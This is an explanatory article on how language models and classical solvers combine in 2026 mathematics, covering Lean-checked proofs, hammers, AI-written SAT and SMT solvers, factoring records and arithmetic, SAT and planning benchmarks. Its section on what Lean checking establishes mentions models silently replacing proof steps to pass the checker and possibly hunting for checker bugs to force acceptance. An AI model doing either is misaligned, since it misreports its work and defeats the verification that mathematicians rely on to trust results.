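In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a shape with n faces in d dimensions can be connected by a path of at most n − d edges. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and any two of its corners are at most three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010 with 86 faces in 43 dimensions. This left open the polynomial version of the conjecture, that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d. The question matters in optimization because the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves along the edges of such a shape.

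An OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026, and the disproof passed Lean's checker. Sophie Huiberts, who called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization, and Gil Kalai, who has worked on it since the early 1990s, explained the disproof to other mathematicians on their blogs. Santos disproved the original Hirsch conjecture with a single shape, but disproving the polynomial version requires an infinite family of shapes, because any single shape satisfies some polynomial bound with large enough coefficients.

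### Why saturation could not reach these proofs

A saturation prover can only work with the facts in its input. For the magma problems, a single equation was often enough. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes one line of Lean, but that line depends on definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and the zeta function, and a proof needs theorems about all of them. Mathlib, which supplies this background, has over two million lines (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

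A large library also makes the search harder. The full Riemann proof contains about 1.5 million definitions and theorems. A prover given all of these would have about a trillion pairs to consider in the first round alone, and no way to identify the few hundred definitions and theorems that mattered for its next step.

The new definitions are a bigger obstacle, because saturation derives consequences in the vocabulary of the original problem. Some provers introduce new symbols, but mostly to abbreviate existing formulas. Nothing in the process would lead a prover to invent chains of theta lifts or a price for arrays.

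A symbolic prover also can't state a useful lemma before deriving it, so it would have to reach the bound on prime sums through an enormous number of small inferences. It would then probably postpone using the bound, as it does with other long clauses. A language model can write the lemma first, check that it implies the theorem, and then spend weeks proving it.

More computing power doesn't solve this. Shortly before the proof appeared, another project used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to height 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes figures of 240 million lines of code and 240,000 processor hours for that project. That is 14 times as much code as the general proof, and the result doesn't cover the infinitely many zeros higher up.

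The case is weaker for the easier problems. Neither Tsoukalas and colleagues nor Adamczewski reports running a classical prover on the same statements. Some of the OEIS conjectures might have short proofs that a prover could find if someone selected the right facts from the library.

### Whether the networks deserve the credit

These results count as victories for neural networks, even though the proofs would be worthless without the checker, which is a symbolic program. The checker doesn't find proofs. The smaller models in the Erdős experiment had the same checker and solved none of the nine problems. Lean has existed since 2013, and for most of that time it mainly checked theorems that people had already proved on paper.

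Besides approving the finished proof, the checker returns error messages that show the model where an attempt went wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues partly credit this feedback for the basic agent's success. They didn't test an agent without it, so we don't know how much it contributed.

For very long proofs, the checker is indispensable. If errors were independent and averaged one per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of being free of errors. OpenAI's collection of October 2026 gives a small example of what happens without a checker. More than half of its 722 papers had no Lean code, and OpenAI later withdrew three of these because of a sign error.

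Other symbolic programs also contributed. The models in *OEIS Open* could use the computer algebra systems SageMath and SymPy, and Aristotle used a symbolic engine for geometry. Lean itself has commands that carry out routine algebra or search for short proofs, and people wrote most of its library, Mathlib. The complete systems are therefore hybrids, although the networks found the arguments, which nobody had managed before.

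### What "checked in Lean" establishes

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why that phrase can mean less than it seems to. The most common problem is a mistake in the formal statement. For example, someone might formalize Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

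An expert would spot that mistake immediately, but mistakes are harder to spot when a statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem, because its definition was already in Mathlib and experts had examined it.

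Sometimes the Lean code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with code, around 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

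A correct theorem can also come with a faulty explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow did not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. When a model translates a prose proof into Lean, it can repair or replace a step without any notice so that the proof passes the checker, in which case Lean guarantees the formal theorem but not the prose proof.

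The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N by 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's official checker accepted the disproof because it failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. An independent checker, nanoda, did inspect that part, but a week-old version of it also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a fix was ready an hour after someone isolated the error.

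De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical and knows of no case where a second checker caught an error the first had missed. AI makes the issue more pressing because models are good at finding such bugs. A model pushed to produce a proof might deliberately look for a bug, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

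Lean's developers responded with a checker that has a correctness proof of its own. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote the checker, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche is the checker that took three minutes on the Riemann proof. Claude wrote both that proof and con-leche, but the verification does not depend on Claude alone. Lean's official checker verified con-leche's correctness proof, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

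After all these checks, an error in the Riemann proof is extremely unlikely, but mathematicians still have to work out why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein began writing a guide in conventional language with the help of several AI models. By November 22 it was 265 pages long and derived the hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements, none of which it fully proved in prose.

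## How proof assistants and AI agents use classical solvers

A formal proof of a deep theorem contains thousands of small steps that need no new ideas, such as showing that a number is positive or that two expressions are equal. Proof assistants have long passed such steps to classical solvers, and language models that write formal proofs can use them too. Models also translate ordinary questions into logic for a solver to answer, and they have recently begun to write solvers.

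### How a hammer fills in a proof step

Suppose we know that a divides b and that a divides c, and want to prove that a divides b + 5c. A hammer does this in four steps:

1. It searches the library for lemmas that might help. Here it needs "if x divides y and z, then x divides y + z" and "if x divides y, then x divides any multiple of y". It will also pick some that turn out to be useless.
2. It translates the goal and the lemmas into the language of an automated prover. With D(x, y) for "x divides y", the lemmas become "not-D(x, y) or not-D(x, z) or D(x, y + z)" and "not-D(x, y) or D(x, k·y)".
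3. The prover adds the negated goal, not-D(a, b + 5c), and looks for a contradiction. The first lemma reduces the negated goal to "not-D(a, b) or not-D(a, 5c)". Since a divides b, only not-D(a, 5c) remains. The second lemma reduces this to not-D(a, c), which contradicts what we know.
4. The prover reports which lemmas it used, and a weaker prover inside the proof assistant finds a proof again from those lemmas alone. The proof checker then checks this second proof, so a bug in the external prover can't produce a false theorem.

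Rebuilding the proof is harder in the proof assistant Agda, because Vampire proves everything by contradiction and Agda generally doesn't accept such proofs. Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) solve this for goals of the form "if these facts hold, so does G" by replacing "false" with G throughout Vampire's proof. The negated goal, "G implies false", becomes "G implies G", which is trivially true, and the final line changes from "false" to G. Their prototype automatically proved properties of a number system that had taken Agda specialists two full days to prove.

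### LeanHammer's success rates

Isabelle has had a successful hammer since the 2000s, but Lean had no general one until *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer. Its neural network, which has 82 million weights, chooses lemmas from about 265,000 theorems and definitions. LeanHammer gives 32 of them to Aesop, a search tool inside Lean that tries applying them directly, and 16 to the external prover Zipperposition.

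Zhu and colleagues tested it on 500 Mathlib theorems that they had kept out of the network's training data. They also tried other ways of choosing lemmas, and ran the system with Zipperposition switched off:

| Lemmas supplied | Proved without the external prover | Proved with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Chosen by hand-written rules | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Chosen by the network | 24.1% | 30.1% |
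| Taken from the human proof | 27.7% | 41.0% |

The external symbolic prover helps more when it is given better lemmas. It is useless here without any, adds 6 percentage points with the network's lemmas, and adds 13 with those from the human proof. The network and the hand-written rules also find different lemmas, since together they prove 35.9% of the theorems.

Even with the lemmas from the human proof, LeanHammer fails on 59% of the theorems. Some of these need induction or arithmetic, which its provers don't handle, and others use features of Lean that are hard to translate. On six Lean projects outside Mathlib, it proved an average of 20.7% of the test theorems when the network chose lemmas for it and 14.9% when it had none.

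### Lean's solver tactics

A tactic is a command that constructs part of a proof. Several of Lean's tactics are small classical solvers, each for a particular kind of goal, and they need few or no library lemmas.

Lean's bv_decide tactic proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers, such as (x and y) + (x or y) = x + y, where "and" and "or" work on each pair of bits. If x is 6 and y is 3, the left side is 2 + 7 and the right side is 6 + 3. The tactic makes each bit a true-or-false variable, negates the statement, and gives the resulting clauses to a SAT solver. If the solver finds them contradictory, it returns a proof for Lean to check. For 64-bit numbers, this proves the statement for all 2¹²⁸ pairs without trying them one by one.

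The tactic linarith proves linear inequalities by searching for multiples of the known inequalities that add up to the goal. For example, adding x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5 gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y ≤ 3. Once the multiples are found, checking them takes only arithmetic. A related tactic, omega, also uses the fact that the variables are whole numbers, so it can show that 2x = 2y + 1 has no solution. It also handles Lean's rule that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, a detail that language models get wrong.

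The tactic grind resembles an SMT solver and is particularly useful for equalities. Suppose that applying f to a three times gives a, and that applying it five times also gives a. Replacing the first three of the five applications with a shows that applying f twice gives a. Replacing the first two of the three applications with a then shows that f(a) = a. This method, called congruence closure, groups equal expressions and merges two groups whenever their members must be equal.

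A model that writes Lean can call any of these tactics with a single word. Without them, it would have to write out the chain of replacements or the multiples itself, and one mistake would make the proof fail.

### A model that plans and provers that finish

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Isabelle agent in which the language model writes only the outline of a proof. The agent passes the small goals to automated provers such as E and SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5.

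One of their examples is a binary search tree, which stores smaller numbers to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. The claim is that inserting x adds x to the stored numbers and changes nothing else. The model proposes induction on the tree. For an empty tree, it writes only "Obvious", which sends the goal to the provers. For a tree with v at the top, it splits the proof into the cases x < v, x = v and x > v. For x < v, it states the lemma that x goes into the left part of the tree, and again leaves the details to the provers.

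With GPT-6 Sol, the agent solved every problem in miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in a formal language, for an average of $0.17 per problem in model use. With GPT-5.5, it proved 89.2% of the goals in NTP4VC-Pearl, which come from verifying computer programs, for about $3.90 per success.

Xu and colleagues didn't test their agent without the provers, so these scores don't show how much the provers contributed. Their main comparison was with an Amazon agent that could also call Isabelle's provers. On 50 of the program-verification goals, with the same language model, Xu and colleagues' agent proved 92% and Amazon's proved 38%. The difference must come from the agents' design, since both had the same automation.

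Part of the difference comes from how each agent presents the proof to the model. Xu and colleagues' agent shows it a tree of goals, each with its current state, while Amazon's has it edit a text file and look up errors by line number. Xu and colleagues also built a text-editing agent for their own proof language, which proved 80.6% of a set of 31 goals, compared with 93.5% for the tree version. Besides having access to strong provers, the model therefore has to divide the work into goals that they can finish.

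### Correct answers to the wrong formula

Outside proof assistants, a language model often translates a question from English into logic for a solver to answer, so a mistranslation can make the answer wrong even when the solver works correctly.

Suppose someone writes, "Ann and Ben are students. Every student read a book", and asks whether Ann and Ben must have read the same book. The writer means:

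for every student y, there is a book x that y read.

The model instead writes:

there is a book x such that every student y read x.

The model's version changes only the order of "for every" and "there is". The solver applies this version to Ann and to Ben and correctly deduces that both read the book x. But under the intended meaning, Ann might have read only *Emma* and Ben only *Dracula*, so the right answer is no. The solver's output contains no sign that the model's version was wrong.

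In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often three small language models, with roughly four to seven billion weights each, make translation errors. They compared the translations with reference formulas. On three standard sets of logic puzzles, 66% to 74% of the translations matched, but on a new set of longer sentences, only 23% did. Of the 3,000 translations in the new set, 1,288 were malformed, which a program detects immediately. Another 1,020 were well formed but didn't match the reference, and these are more dangerous because a solver will accept them.

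Some of the mismatches may be valid readings, since "every student read a book" can also mean they all read the same book. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences in such collections had more than one acceptable translation.

They then tested how translation errors affect the final answers. A symbolic program answered each question from the first usable translations, without checking them. In a second test, it answered only if a separate program had confirmed every translation. The percentages below follow from their published scores:

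| Puzzle set | Unchecked: right | Unchecked: wrong | Checked: right | Checked: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 0% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 11.2% | 70.2% | 0% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 0.7% | 56.7% | 0% |

The system left the remaining questions unanswered. Without the checks, it gave wrong answers to more than 10% of the questions on two of the sets. The checks removed all the wrong answers but left about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered, because one unconfirmed sentence is enough to stop the system from solving a puzzle.

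The checking program uses a hand-written English grammar to derive the possible readings of each sentence. It then uses Z3 to search for a situation in which the model's formula and a given reading differ in truth value. If none exists, the two are equivalent and the program accepts the translation. Language models were much worse at checking translations. On the longer sentences, one model accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the incorrect ones.

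These results come from simple, controlled English, and the checking program needs special settings for each type of puzzle. The translation models were also far weaker than the best models of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often the best models make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved Szeider's constraint problems by running and revising its code, which suggests that stronger models do much better. But running the code mainly exposes errors that cause a failure or an implausible answer. It probably wouldn't expose the error in the example above, because "yes, they read the same book" is a plausible answer.

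### Solvers written by AI agents

Language models can also write a symbolic solver, which then runs on ordinary processors without a neural network. Solvers written this way have improved quickly.

AutoSAT, an early system, had a language model rewrite selected heuristics in a SAT solver. Sun and co-authors report that it beat the old solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets, but beat the leading solver, Kissat, on only four. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let agents change entire solvers. The agents started from five solvers that people had entered in the 2024 SAT competition. In each of 70 rounds, they planned a change, edited the code, and tested the new version on that year's problems.

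Yu and colleagues then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition problems, which the agents had never used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. The improvement is clear but small compared with what the five original solvers already provided. The process also depended on strict testing, which led the system to discard eleven versions that crashed on some problems, four that failed the correctness checks, and nine that were much slower.

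Later projects started without an existing solver. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), Janota and Olšák had an agent write a complete SMT solver for equalities, using the congruence closure method described above. The solver was competitive on standard problems, but the agent seemed unable to make it output full proofs for unsatisfiable ones.

*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) describes primo, an SMT solver for linear inequalities over the real numbers. Agents based on Claude and GPT models wrote about 35,000 lines of code in a month. They were told not to look at other solvers' source code, but they used existing libraries, including a SAT solver. Janota and Jakubův found that the agents were best at turning ideas from research papers into working code. People still had to choose the next target and notice when an agent had ignored part of a paper.

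With its default settings, primo solved 1,536 of 1,753 standard problems within 30 seconds each. A tuning program, also written by an agent, raised this to 1,599. OpenSMT, which won this category in the 2026 SMT competition, solved 1,578, but Janota and Jakubův ran it with its default settings. Of the 77 problems that primo gained through tuning, 62 came from a single family. OpenSMT was better at proving that a problem has no solution, doing so for 637 of the problems known to be unsatisfiable, against 614 for primo. With the competition's limit of 20 minutes, primo's overall lead shrank to 504 problems against 502.

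AI-written automated provers seem to be further behind. The prover VIP, which entered the 2026 CASC championship, was developed quickly with extensive help from a language model. In the proceedings edited by Sutcliffe, its developers write that they don't expect it to match Vampire or E. Because VIP was rushed, it isn't a good measure of what the best agents could do with more time.

A user may reasonably hesitate to trust a solver that no person wrote. Janota and Jakubův tested primo on random formulas, but found some bugs only after writing extra tests by hand. A better safeguard is to check each answer, which works regardless of who wrote the solver. The SAT Competition awards separate prizes to AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, but its main track requires them, like all other solvers, to supply a certificate that a checker can verify for every answer (*Competition Tracks*).

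### The 2026 factoring records

AI agents can also make existing mathematical software run faster. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes, and the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026, 16 days apart. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of Cognition's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

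The agents adapted open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The factoring was still a classical computation. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors.

The number field sieve is the best known classical method for factoring numbers of this size. By the usual formula, it needs six or seven times as much work for an 896-bit number as for an 829-bit one, and about 30 times as much for a 1,024-bit number as for an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors. The records are strong evidence that agents can adapt complicated software to new hardware, but they don't show that a language model can factor large numbers.

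### Processor time and model costs

LeanHammer took an average of 6.6 seconds per theorem on one processor core, or about a hundredth of a cent if a core costs five cents an hour. Xu and colleagues' agent cost 17 cents per miniF2F problem with GPT-6 Sol, nearly 2,000 times as much. With Claude Opus 4.8, Xu and colleagues' agent took about six minutes per problem on the problems that it and Amazon's agent both solved.

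The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the systems worked on different problems and LeanHammer proved less than a third of its theorems, while the agent proved all of its own. But the figures suggest trying the hammer first. At these prices, doing so breaks even if one attempt in 1,900 succeeds and saves a model run. Even if every attempt ran to LeanHammer's limit of 300 seconds, only about one in 40 would need to succeed.

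The savings could be large in program verification. Xu and colleagues estimate that the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, which covers about 10,000 lines of code, involves around 70,000 goals. Proving them all would cost almost $900,000 at $12.60 each, the average cost they quote for another proof agent. Developers also have to redo some of the proofs whenever the program changes.

Harder problems cost more for either method. Another agent, Aleph, costs $68 per problem on the Putnam university competition, where it solves 99.4%. For solvers, SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that the winner of the 2026 SAT competition's main track solved 276 problems with up to 5,000 seconds for each. At five cents per core-hour, this is at most seven cents per problem. The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 301 on 800 cores with up to 200 seconds for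 each, which would cost up to about $2.20 per problem.

### The best tool for each kind of problem

The choice below is based on a direct comparison for some kinds of problem. For others, such as SAT problems, it is based on how well one method works and the resources the alternative needs.

| Kind of problem | Best tool in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large true-or-false formulas | SAT solver | SAtRes: 276 competition problems solved by the main-track winner; a language model needs far more computation per step |
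| Linear inequalities | SMT solver, whether people or AI wrote it | Janota and Jakubův: 1,599 of 1,753 problems for primo, 1,578 for OpenSMT |
| Implications between short algebraic laws | Automated prover | Vampire settled all but 1,062 of 22 million |
| Small steps in a formal proof | Solver tactic or hammer first, then a language model | Zhu and colleagues: 30.1% of Mathlib test theorems, in 6.6 seconds on average |
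| Program-verification goals that need a plan | Language model that calls provers | Xu and colleagues: 89.2% proved, though without a test of the model alone |
| Constraint problems in ordinary language | Language model that translates for a solver, with a check on the translation | Szeider: all 101 problems right when the model could revise its code |
| Olympiad geometry | Symbolic solver with hand-written constructions, if cost matters | Duan and colleagues: 28 of 30 problems without a network |
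| Integrals | No clear winner; differentiate the answer to check it | Shalyt and colleagues: language models solved some variants that computer algebra systems missed, but nobody seems to have run a fair test of current systems |
| Open problems that need new concepts | Language model with a proof checker | The Riemann hypothesis and the exponent of matrix multiplication |

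## Whether the gap narrows as problems grow and models improve

Classical programs usually stay exact on larger problems but take longer, while language models make more mistakes. Newer models can handle much larger problems before the mistakes begin, so a result from 2025 may be a poor guide to the best models now. How far this trend will go depends partly on what people mean by scaling.

### Four meanings of scaling

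"Scaling" can refer to any of these changes:

- training a network with more weights on more data
- letting a trained model write more steps before it answers
- improving the training method
- giving the model tools, such as a Python interpreter or a solver

UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes networks with 2 to 12 layers that researchers trained in the standard way to multiply two four-digit numbers. All of them got less than 1% right, so adding layers didn't help.

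In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), changing the training method greatly improved a network's accuracy at multiplication. Some training examples gave only the product, while others also showed every step of the school method. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included the steps, the network got almost no products right after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, raised its accuracy to 100%. The network had probably already learned to write out the steps but usually imitated the more common short answers.

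Models can also multiply much longer numbers when they write out the steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit products right without writing any steps, but five-digit products are too hard for even frontier models to do this way. A single transformer pass is limited to TC⁰, but that doesn't explain the failure, because multiplication is in TC⁰. Instead, training seems not to find a way to do it in one pass. With written steps, the best models now multiply 20-digit numbers correctly.

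Longer reasoning can also make a weak model worse. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested models on 220 long sums and products. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion weights, solved 23 when it answered directly and three when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-27B, about 34 times as large, solved 121. But a larger model isn't always better. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had five small models answer 16,991 shorter products directly. The 0.8-billion-weight Qwen model got 61% right, and the two-billion-weight version got 56%.

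Model quality still matters when models have tools. Szeider ran his constraint-solving agent with several models on a sample of ten problems, giving each model the same Python tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all ten, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 87% of the time and the DeepSeek and Grok models 80% to 83%.

### Long sums and products

In 2025, frontier models were still unreliable at adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems from that period 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. The six that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

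In most of the errors, the model either shifted one of the numbers by a few places or mishandled a carry in a borderline column. In 145 + 254, for example, the tens column adds up to 9, so nothing carries. A model that carries anyway writes 499 instead of 399. These two kinds of error made up 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Errors in borderline carries seemed largely independent of one another, so each additional borderline carry lowers the chance of a correct sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result wrongly.

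Mohsenvand's test shows how much had changed by autumn 2026. It had 20 problems at each length, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of the 220, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits. Five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199, and most of their failures came from running out of the 32,768 tokens allowed.

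The prompts and lengths differed from those of Bie and colleagues, so the two tests allow only a rough comparison, but the improvement is clearly large. An informal test, sanand0 (2025), *LLM Mental Math*, also suggests improvement. No model multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly in May 2025, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in June 2026. The 2025 score is unreliable, though, because the script rounded the expected answer and may have marked correct products wrong.

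A conventional program adds two 1,000-digit numbers exactly in microseconds. The best language models are now almost as accurate at these lengths but use vastly more computation. Their errors are hard to notice, since GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums looked just like its correct ones. The 40 longest sums had 26,000 columns in total, so if each wrong sum contained one slip, GPT-6.1 Sol made about one slip per 9,000 columns. At that rate, it would get a 10,000-digit sum right about a third of the time.

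### Networks that are exact at every length

Some much smaller networks can calculate exactly with numbers of any length because their designers restrict what each step can depend on. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to do arithmetic on a digital sheet of squared paper. At each step, the network receives only three cells and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code moves to the next column and copies the results onto the sheet. For addition, two of the cells each contain one of ten digits or a blank, and the third contains one of two carry values, so there are only 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs, however long the numbers are.

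The operations have 2,446 views in total. The trained network handled all of them correctly, while the original model handled only 12. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that a network of this kind is correct on inputs of every length exactly when it is correct on every view it can encounter. The trained network is therefore guaranteed to be correct on inputs of every length, which testing it on a sample of long sums could not establish. It also solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

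A second theorem shows that ordinary language models can't get the same guarantee from testing. If each step can also depend on all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought, then for any finite set of tests there is a possible network that passes them all and fails on a longer problem. In the proof's example, a slight influence from earlier steps grows with the length of the text until it changes an answer. The theorem doesn't imply that every language model fails at some length.

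Other small networks show the same benefit from restricting each step. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) trained a network of 321 weights on numbers of up to six bits, and the network multiplied correctly in every test up to 4,096 bits. It takes more steps on longer numbers, 4,106 at the largest size. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), recurrent networks that learned to use a tool on five-digit sums added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly.

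None of these systems is a practical replacement for a calculator. Mohsenvand's system took a median of seven seconds on a laptop to divide two numbers to ten decimal places, and it relies on hand-written code to lay out the problem. But the systems show that neural networks can perform long exact calculations, and that more weights are not the main requirement.

### Random 3-SAT

Satisfiability problems require search as well as accuracy. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables or their negations. Almost every formula is satisfiable below about 4.26 clauses per variable, and almost none is above it. Search is also hardest around this ratio. Solvers usually find a solution quickly below it and reach contradictions early well above it.

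Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on random formulas and used the classical solver MiniSat to find the right answers. They began with 75 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5, with 320 formulas at each ratio. Most models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% at the lowest ratio and fell toward zero at the highest ones. These scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well the models can solve the formulas.

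To remove this bias, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with an almost identical satisfiable one. They changed a literal or deleted a clause, then used MiniSat to check that the new formula had a solution. A model scored only if it got both formulas right, so always answering "satisfiable" would score 0% and flipping a coin would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about 20% of its runs with 50 variables finished. Models without special training in reasoning mostly scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) addresses the same bias by requiring a model that answers "satisfiable" to give an assignment that works.

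The reasoning models did much better on 2-SAT, where each clause has only two literals and a fast algorithm can solve the problem without trial and error. GPT-5 still did very well with 50 variables. Both tests require it to read and keep track of clauses, so its difficulty with 3-SAT seems to come mostly from the search.

The formulas that are hard for language models are not the same ones that are hard for solvers. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) used formulas built from graphs. Each edge is a true-or-false variable, and each vertex has a rule that sets whether the number of true edges touching it must be odd or even. Every edge touches two vertices, so the counts at all the vertices must add up to an even number, and rules that together require an odd total contradict each other. A solver can prove this contradiction quickly on graphs shaped like a ladder, but on highly connected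 graphs every resolution proof of the contradiction is exponentially long. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had a median of 117 conflicts on the ladders and 5,550 on the highly connected graphs.

The three language models in the main comparison showed no such pattern. Two were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the ladders, while the third was 32 points less accurate. Verma also renamed the variables and reordered the clauses in five pigeonhole formulas without changing their logic. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, so it was probably relying on how the formulas looked.

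These results probably understate what the best current models can do. Verma's three models are open models well behind the frontier, the newest model in Zhang and colleagues' test is GPT-5, and apparently nobody has repeated either test with models from late 2026. Newer models would probably do much better at 50 variables, but a solver settles random formulas of that size in a fraction of a second. As *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) points out, solvers usually take much less time on formulas from real applications than on random ones. Solvers also keep improving. AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the 2025 SAT Competition, was made by using language models to optimize an existing solver.

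### Planning

A language model has overtaken individual classical solvers on planning problems, in which the solver must find a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. For instance, it might have to deliver packages to several cities with a limited number of trucks.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the latest International Planning Competition. In Blocksworld, where the solver restacks piles of blocks, the tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a commonly used earlier test. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings, which doesn't affect the planners:

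| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from a few domains. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where the best planner solved 38, and 44 in another, where the best planner solved 31. But in Rovers, which involves planning the work of exploration vehicles, it solved 16 while the planner LAMA solved 34. If the best of the three planners were used in each domain, they would solve 253 tasks in total, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the overall result is closer to a tie than a win for the model.

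The effect of random names has shrunk quickly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks with random names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. It never recognized the other four domains, and it lost seven tasks across them in total.

The models can also produce very long plans, including a valid one with 1,729 steps from GPT-5. But the planners typically needed seconds on one core, while the models ran on large clusters of graphics processors. Planners also remain well ahead when the plan must be the shortest possible, according to Corrêa and colleagues.

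### Long runs of simple steps

Some tests involve no search, so the model only has to carry out a known procedure. In Pai and Xian (2026), *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, the open model gpt-oss-120b computes MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit number. It must make 196 tool calls in the right order. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next.

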